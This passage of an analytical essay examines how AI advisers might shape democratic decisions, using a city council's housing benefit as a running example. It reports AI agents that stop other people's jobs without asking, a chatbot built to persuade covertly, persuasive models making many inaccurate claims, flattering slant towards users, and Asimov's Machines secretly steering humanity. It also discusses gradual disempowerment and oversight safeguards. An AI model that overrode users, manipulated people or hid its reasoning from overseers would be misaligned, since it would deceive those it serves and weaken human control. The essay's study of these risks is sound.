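| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives Y the highest score, although most raters like X best. Without Z, X would have won by 60% to 40%. Adding Z, which is nobody's first choice, changes the winner and so violates Arrow's independence condition. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models are especially prone to this problem because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of near-copies in the sample can then affect the scores, though it has nothing to do with what people want.

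They also report that many prominent developers first reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to the majority's choice. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. X wins both of its contests, so it would now come first. A step that looks like routine data cleaning has changed which letter the model learns to write.

A Borda count has the advantage of tending to favour answers that few people strongly object to, though critics usually say that such answers can be bland. A more serious problem is that comparisons do not record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grants less. Suppose that including this information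 reduces the benefit to each of the 80% who are well off by one point and raises it for each of the others by 50. The average benefit would rise by 9.2 points, yet four out of five users would prefer an answer without the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects.

A single score also hides disagreement. An answer with a middling score may leave every rater indifferent, or half may love it while the other half find it offensive. Raters who understand the system can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under a Borda count.

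Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, to make disagreement among raters visible. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2% compared with 68.2%). Using the bottom of the range is a separate choice from estimating the range, and it gives the most critical view the most weight.

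### Choosing the rule in the open

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that if training applies a voting rule in any case, developers might as well choose it deliberately. They propose reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, which uses methods from social choice to combine raters' judgments. In current practice, the training procedure resolves disagreements as a side effect.

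Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, extend the idea well beyond raters' feedback. They describe "collective control", in which the people a system affects would help decide whether to build it, which data it learns from, what it optimises and when it is ready for release. They match these decisions to voting problems that theorists have already studied. For example, the highest acceptable error rate could be the median of people's preferred limits. A company that trains its model on written principles could choose them through an election with several winners, so that a large minority gets some of its principles adopted. They observe that, at present, a company's board may simply choose the principles itself.

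They also propose a way to test a finished system. They write it as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

The council's adviser takes a question and what each group has asked for, and gives an answer, so it can be tested for the properties that theorists demand of voting rules. One is participation, which requires that a group never does worse by stating its preferences than by staying silent. The council could put 1,000 questions to the adviser with and without the claimants' submission, and count how often the submission led to an answer that claimants liked less. Another test compares the adviser's answer with the one it gives when it receives no submissions at all. If every group prefers the answer given without submissions, collecting their views has made things worse.

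A system can easily meet some properties for the wrong reason. For example, it treats all groups equally if it ignores everybody. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also suggest looking at many answers over time to see whether the system keeps passing over the same group.

The framework has not been tried on a real system, and it does not settle who should count as affected or how much weight each group should have. The tests also require knowing which of two answers a group prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect reward models or similar methods to provide this, which would bring back the problems of combining opinions within each group. They consider elaborate voting procedures too slow to run each time a model answers a question, but *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation at that point, using simulated viewpoints.

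### Generative social choice

Conventional voting rules need a fixed list of options, which gives power to whoever writes it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, let the options include every statement that anyone could write. They also drop the aim of finding one statement for everybody and look for a short list, called a slate, that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should speak for 20 people. The procedure works like this:

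1. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, judging each candidate by the lowest rating among its 20 keenest supporters.
2. The best candidate joins the slate.
3. The 20 people who rate it highest leave the pool, since they now have a statement.
4. The procedure repeats with the remaining people until there are five statements.

The participants rate only a few examples. The language model uses those ratings and what they wrote in a survey to predict how they would rate these candidates.

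Fish and colleagues proved that if the model wrote the best possible statements and predicted every rating correctly, the slate would have what they call balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the people, and no group large enough to deserve its own statement is left out. Specifically, there can't be 20 people who would all give some other statement at least a certain rating while all rating their assigned statement below that rating.

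The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. One hundred US residents answered the survey, and the procedure produced three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it, and one that expressed discomfort but accepted abortion in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 raters, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

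A much simpler method did nearly as well. When Fish and colleagues gave all the survey answers to GPT-4o and asked for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings, and three felt less than well represented. Most of the success therefore came from the language model and from matching people to the statement that suited them. The full procedure did better on the property it was designed for. The largest group that would have been better served, in the sense of the guarantee, by a single statement from the simpler method's slate had five people, while the largest group that would have been better served by a single statement from the full procedure's slate had nine. Both groups are well below the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, but the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated.

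The guarantee assumes perfect predictions, but GPT-4o's were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, calculated how much such errors weaken it. Suppose that predictions are never off by more than one point, and that the model finds statements with at least 80% of the best possible support. A group then needs 25 members instead of 20 to have a guaranteed claim, and all of them must rate the statement assigned to them more than two points below the level that another statement would reach. Boehmer and colleagues also limit the slate's total length and give larger groups more of it, because two equally long statements would misrepresent a population split nine to one. On three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Kentucky, their method left far fewer groups underrepresented than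 a single prompt did. However, the ratings of those slates came from GPT-4o, not from people.

As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants. The slate would stand only if none of those statements revealed a group that it failed to represent. For the council, a slate would show that a fifth of residents hold a view that a consensus statement might have left out. The council would still have to decide where to set the ceiling, since five statements can contain five different recommended numbers.

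### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The council could instead let AI agents negotiate, either by giving each resident an agent or by having one agent act for all of them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something they shared, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Agents for different people could send each other messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings:

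| Setting | What the score measures | One shared agent | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | Value of changes released in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

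In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged meals and trips, the shared agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often.

The separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing task, many never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Personal assistants often placed the group's order before reading a message about what someone needed. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a better total for the group came partly from overriding individual members.

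The trouble with separate agents seems to lie largely in how they are organised, since much of the gap between them and the shared agent closed when the researchers changed the rules. In the computing task, adding a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first helped teams of four and eight outperform the shared agent, though not teams of sixteen. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. When the software made assistants read their messages before paying, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without that change.

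The results apply only partly to politics. Paliskara and colleagues had assigned a value to every job, so they could identify the best outcome for the group. The council has no such list of values, and it would have to settle the disagreement before it could compile one. A shared agent would have to weigh the families' claims against those of existing claimants by itself, where neither group could watch. It may also be poorly suited to the task because, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers have implicitly built most existing systems to satisfy one dominant user.

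### Whether aggregation can replace deliberation

Every method described so far combines people's existing views. Critics object that democracy also gives people a chance to change their minds after hearing from others. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) tested whether language models can carry out this kind of deliberation. Groups of five AI agents, using models from late 2025, discussed 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The study's 1,980 runs included some without discussion, for comparison.

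The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, about the same as the 2.98 of a human comparison group. Flechtner also measured whether participants' agreement on policies came to match their agreement on reasons, a sign that a group understands what it disagrees about. On this index, human assemblies gained 0.099, while the models gained only 0.029, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The models did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and got worse on some of the most ethically disputed ones.

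The models' views at the start were about a third as varied as those of human assemblies. During discussion, people's views moved closer together, while the models' views moved slightly apart. In a smaller trial, Flechtner gave the models distinct personas based on real participants' answers. This made the models more varied than the humans but did not improve their reasoning as a group.

These findings count most heavily against systems in which agents deliberate on people's behalf, as they do on Habermolt. Flechtner extends the criticism to the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, where the evidence is less direct because real people supply the opinions and judge the results. Flechtner argues that a high rating can't show whether people took one another's reasons into account or the machine found wording that nobody minded. Schneier, who is much more hopeful about AI in politics,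 also calls human deliberation crucial to a functioning democracy.

Deliberation also needs aggregation, since people often still disagree when the discussion ends. But it can make their views easier to combine. Majority votes among the council's three groups formed a cycle because each policy was some group's last choice. Suppose the people looking for a flat meet existing claimants, hear how they manage on their current payments, and decide they would rather raise those payments than raise the ceiling. Raising payments would then beat both other policies, so an adviser couldn't defeat it by changing the order of the votes.

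## When advice becomes decision

If councillors adopt whatever an adviser recommends, the adviser decides what the council does, even without controlling the order of the votes.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

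Aghion and Tirole explain this by who knows what. A principal can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. An uninformed principal who intervenes would probably pick something worse. In their model, the best project is worth B to the principal. The subordinate finds a project with probability e, and on average it gives the principal a fraction α of B. A principal who knows nothing approves it and expects αeB, while an informed one gets the full B. The gain from becoming informed is therefore:

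(1 − αe)B

Suppose the right choice is worth €100,000 to the city. If an adviser finds a project half the time and its projects deliver 60% of the possible value, the council gains €70,000 on average by becoming informed itself. If both figures rise to 95%, it gains only €9,750. The better adviser makes the council's own research about a seventh as valuable, so a sensible council would do less of it.

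Overload and urgency have a similar effect, because they leave the principal less time to learn. Aghion and Tirole see one advantage in this, because subordinates show more initiative when their superiors rarely interfere. That advantage hardly applies to a machine, whose effort doesn't depend on whether its advice is likely to be followed.

### How good advice could empty the right to decide

Their model treats the adviser's quality as something the principal already knows. A more worrying argument drops that assumption:

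1. In each single case, it is rational to defer to a better adviser.
2. People who always defer stop checking.
3. People who stop checking can no longer tell good advice from bad.

If all three are true, officials end up with a right to decide that they can't use, although nobody took it from them.

The case for deferring is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, an official 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

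| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser right** | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| **Adviser wrong** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The official and the adviser disagree on 230 questions, and the adviser is right on 190 of those, or 83%. An official who always defers gets 950 answers right, compared with 800 for one who never does.

These are averages, and an official may know some cases better than the adviser. Suppose the official is right 97% of the time about claims from one familiar housing estate, where the adviser is still right 95% of the time. The official is then right in 63% of their disagreements there, and would make fewer mistakes by overruling the adviser on that estate and deferring elsewhere than by always deferring. But the official has to know which cases they judge better than the adviser, and that takes practice.

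Deferring looks even better when the official shares more of the adviser's mistakes, although the official is then less useful as a check. If the official recognises only 20 of the adviser's 50 errors instead of 40, the adviser is right in 89% of disagreements.

### Doctors, central banks and Asimov's Machines

People have long deferred to experts without losing all control over them. Most patients can't check a diagnosis and don't try, so people do seem to stop checking when they defer. Others check instead, including licensing bodies, researchers and doctors who give second opinions.

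Medicine also shows that bad advice can last when nobody can check it well. For centuries patients accepted bloodletting, and neither they nor their doctors could tell that it usually did more harm than good. Systematic comparison of patients' outcomes exposed the error without requiring patients to become experts.

Central banks are a good model for advice to governments. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates but kept the right to set the inflation target. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. Most voters wouldn't know what interest rate to choose, but they could see something had gone wrong when inflation reached 11% in 2022. People who have stopped checking an adviser's work can still recognise bad results, provided someone other than the adviser sets the goal and the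 results are visible. A machine that advises a council on housing benefit has no such target unless the council sets one.

Both examples depend on many human experts outside the institution who can judge its work. If machines did most expert work, fewer people would keep the skills needed to judge it, and machines giving second opinions might make the same errors as the machines they were checking.

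Isaac Asimov imagined the extreme case in "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 story. Four Machines guide the world economy. Engineers used earlier machines to design them, so no engineer can check their reasoning any longer. Small failures appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines already allow for disobedience and produce the small failures to reduce their opponents' influence, because they judge that humanity needs the Machines. They don't explain this because the explanation would hurt people.

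Byerley keeps his office and its formal authority throughout. The story also raises a difficulty that the three-step argument leaves out, which is that people can't check an adviser by refusing its advice if it predicts the refusal. But Asimov stipulates that the Machines are benevolent and almost never wrong. Calvin accepts their rule because she thinks humanity never controlled its future and was always at the mercy of economic forces and war. Her argument is weaker for a city council, which can change its benefit rules whenever it likes.

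### When a score counts as a decision

European judges have already had to rule on whether advice can amount to a decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept secret how it weighted the factors behind it. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions.

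The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when it "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan in almost all cases.

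The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind its score, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. The ruling therefore places legal duties on whoever effectively makes the decision, even if someone else formally makes it. Such scoring is now forbidden unless an exception applies, for example where national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), notes that the German court still had to assess whether German law contains a valid exception.

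It is harder to tell when an adviser to officials has a determining role. How often officials follow the advice is a poor measure, because in the calculation above, an official who never looked at it would still match it 77% of the time. A better measure is how often the official switches to the adviser's answer in the 230 cases where they would have decided differently. If they switch in 225 of them, the adviser is in effect deciding. An office can measure this only if officials record their own view before they see the advice.

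The ruling is also narrow because it only protects individuals from decisions about them. A family could invoke it if a score determined whether its benefit stopped. But the rule would probably not apply to a recommendation on the income ceiling for the whole city, even if the council adopted it without reading it, because the recommendation concerns no particular person.

### How far AI can change people's minds

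An adviser that supplies answers might also change what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this. British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In a follow-up to one of the experiments a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect on agreement remained.

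*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views unnoticed in ordinary use. The researchers built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the normal assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

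| Test | People in the comparison | Average shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, average conversation | 76,977 across all experiments | 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, most persuasive combination (estimate) | Same experiments | 15.9 points out of 100 |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 1,406 | 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points on a five-point scale) |
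| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth | 2,566 | 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) |

On a yes-or-no version of the basic income question, the open conversation moved support by about 21 percentage points, while the stealth campaign moved it by about one, a shift that could be due to chance.

The stealth version mostly lacked opportunities. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain everything, since people whose habits gave them more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Users still found the stealth assistant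 slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

An official who consults a machine about every case gives it a chance to influence each one, so a government could not rely on such chances being rare. But the machine would have to hide its slant, and the chatbot that hid its slant was the less persuasive one. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. None of the participants were officials who would have to answer for the decision.

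Other experiments suggest that the effects extend beyond answers to policy questions. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations about the candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections shifted preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes.

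Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive in conversations containing more factual claims, whereas tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the quantity of information seems to matter more than its accuracy. This should worry anyone who relies on detailed advice. An official who trusts a recommendation because it makes many factual claims would need to check some of them to know whether that trust is deserved.

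Advisers can also lean towards what their users already believe. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without its memory of earlier conversations. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The results are preliminary and the slant is small, but such flattery is hard to notice because it produces fewer of the disagreements that usually make people check.

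### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends the concern from single decisions to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human interests, even if elections continue.

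Competition can drive this process without a rebellious machine or any single bad decision. A city that insists on slow human judgement falls behind one that follows its adviser, so each city has a reason to defer. The changes also reinforce one another. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on its citizens' work, and those companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. Kulveit and co-authors think the loss of human influence could become permanent and be an existential catastrophe.

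Critics reply that people would use the same technology to defend themselves. If everyone had an AI that served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. On this view, the main danger is still AI that doesn't do what its user wants. The reply works better for individuals than for groups. A mayor may know that following the adviser weakens the council and still follow it because the neighbouring cities do.

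A further objection is that political influence doesn't depend so closely on economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work but often have great political weight because they vote. Kulveit and co-authors could answer that retired voters live in states that still depend on other people's work, so the example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed, which no society has tested. They identify a plausible pressure but give little basis for estimating how strong it would be or how quickly voters and courts would resist it.

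### Safeguards that preserve real authority

Tallinn and Ngo propose a principle of deference, under which designers should be wary of building AI that takes an action after its principal has explicitly told it not to. The principle deliberately covers only prohibitions, so a system may still refuse an instruction, especially an illegal or unethical one. They fear that a system serving what it takes to be a person's ideal preferences might think it understands them better than the person does, and hide information or disobey, as Asimov's Machines do.

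The principle protects formal authority well but does little to protect real authority. A system that only gives advice takes no forbidden action, even if its users depend on it completely. Its freedom to refuse can also influence policy. If it declines to draft an option on ethical grounds, a council without its own staff may never see that option in detail.

Competing advisers help more directly. Suppose the office consults two advisers, each right 95% of the time, and the official decides only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 95 of 1,000 questions. An official who settles 80% of those correctly brings the total to about 979 right answers, compared with 950 for one adviser alone. The official also regains the power to decide those 95 cases. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total falls to about 964. If the disputed cases are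 so hard that the official does no better than chance, the second adviser doesn't improve the total. Competition can also reward agreement rather than accuracy, since a politician free to choose between advisers may prefer the one that agrees with the politician more often.

A published track record lets people judge an adviser without matching its expertise. Among 200 predictions with known outcomes, an adviser that is right 95% of the time makes about 10 mistakes, while one that is right 90% of the time makes about 20. This comparison requires known outcomes, and if the council always adopts the recommended ceiling, it never learns how another would have worked unless it tries one in part of the city. A track record also can't show whether the adviser gave the right weight to taxpayers' interests.

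People affected by a decision can supply evidence that the office would otherwise miss. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU said that a law authorising automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. But if the official who hears a family's challenge consults the same automated adviser before reading the file, the official may simply approve the same answer.

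Governments could also reserve some decisions for people. Aghion and Tirole's account of overload implies that a short list works better than a long one. Councillors who reserve 500 decisions will rubber-stamp most of them, but they might study 20 properly. The model also suggests how they could keep some control over matters they can't study. If an uninformed principal fears one disastrous option, and the subordinate can prove which option that is, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled it out. For example, the council could demand verifiable evidence that a new ceiling won't leave any current claimant homeless, even if it couldn't design the ceiling itself.

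### Levels of democratic control

Somebody also has to set the rules that advisers follow. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale to measure how far a company or government has passed such decisions to a democratic process. They model it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and illustrate it with rules on persuasion by AI.

| Level | Who would decide the rules on AI persuasion |
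|---|---|
| 0 | The company or authority alone |
| 1 | The authority, after a public process makes recommendations |
| 2 | The public process writes the rules, which apply unless the authority amends or vetoes them in a way set in advance |
| 3 | The public process, whose rules are binding if feasible |
| 4 | As level 3, and set conditions trigger the process automatically |
| 5 | Democratic institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

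A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to a poorly informed or unrepresentative process could lock in a bad decision. They therefore also assess the process, including whether its participants are informed, whether they deliberate, and whether it can withstand manipulation.

Those quality checks matter most here because the levels measure only formal authority. A citizens' assembly could make binding rules at level 3 while its members relied on one AI system for every summary and draft, and a panel at level 1 might have real authority if the company always accepted its recommendations. An assessment would have to record how often the participants changed or rejected the machine's drafts.

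### What Burnham's principle would require of an adviser

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

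Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal doesn't say how it would apply to advisers. If control means formal authority, almost every adviser already complies, because a person signs the decision. Albania's virtual minister would comply too, since the prime minister is legally responsible for it.

The requirement that people can tell when AI is going wrong is much harder to meet. An office with an AI adviser would have to compare its recommendations with outcomes regularly and keep some staff who can still judge a case unaided. To step in, the office would have to be able to switch the adviser off and keep paying benefits, which a government could test by switching it off for a week. Few technical guarantees could replace these safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*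 (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

### The cost of refusing better advice

Keeping humans in control also harms some people. In the calculation above, an official who ignores the adviser makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions instead of 50. If each mistake stops a family's housing benefit, 150 more families lose it so that the official can exercise independent judgement, and they might reasonably ask what they gain from that.

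In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still rejected the advice, partly because Semmelweis couldn't explain it in terms of the theories they accepted. A rule that officials must understand a recommendation before they follow it would have supported those doctors, even though the fall in deaths was a good enough reason to follow the advice.

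The strongest form of human control therefore does too much harm where advice has a proven record and mistakes kill people. But people can keep their ability to check the advice without acting on their own worse judgement. Suppose the office has its officials decide 5% of cases without the adviser. At the accuracies above, this adds about 7.5 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If officials instead record their own answer in those cases, then see the advice and normally follow it, the office gets the same practice and comparison in exchange for some of the officials' time. When later evidence shows who was right, the office also learns whether the adviser is getting worse and where officials should overrule it.

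This reasoning applies only to questions with right answers. It gives the council a reason to listen when the adviser predicts how many families each income ceiling would leave unable to pay their rent, but no reason to defer to the adviser on which ceiling to set.
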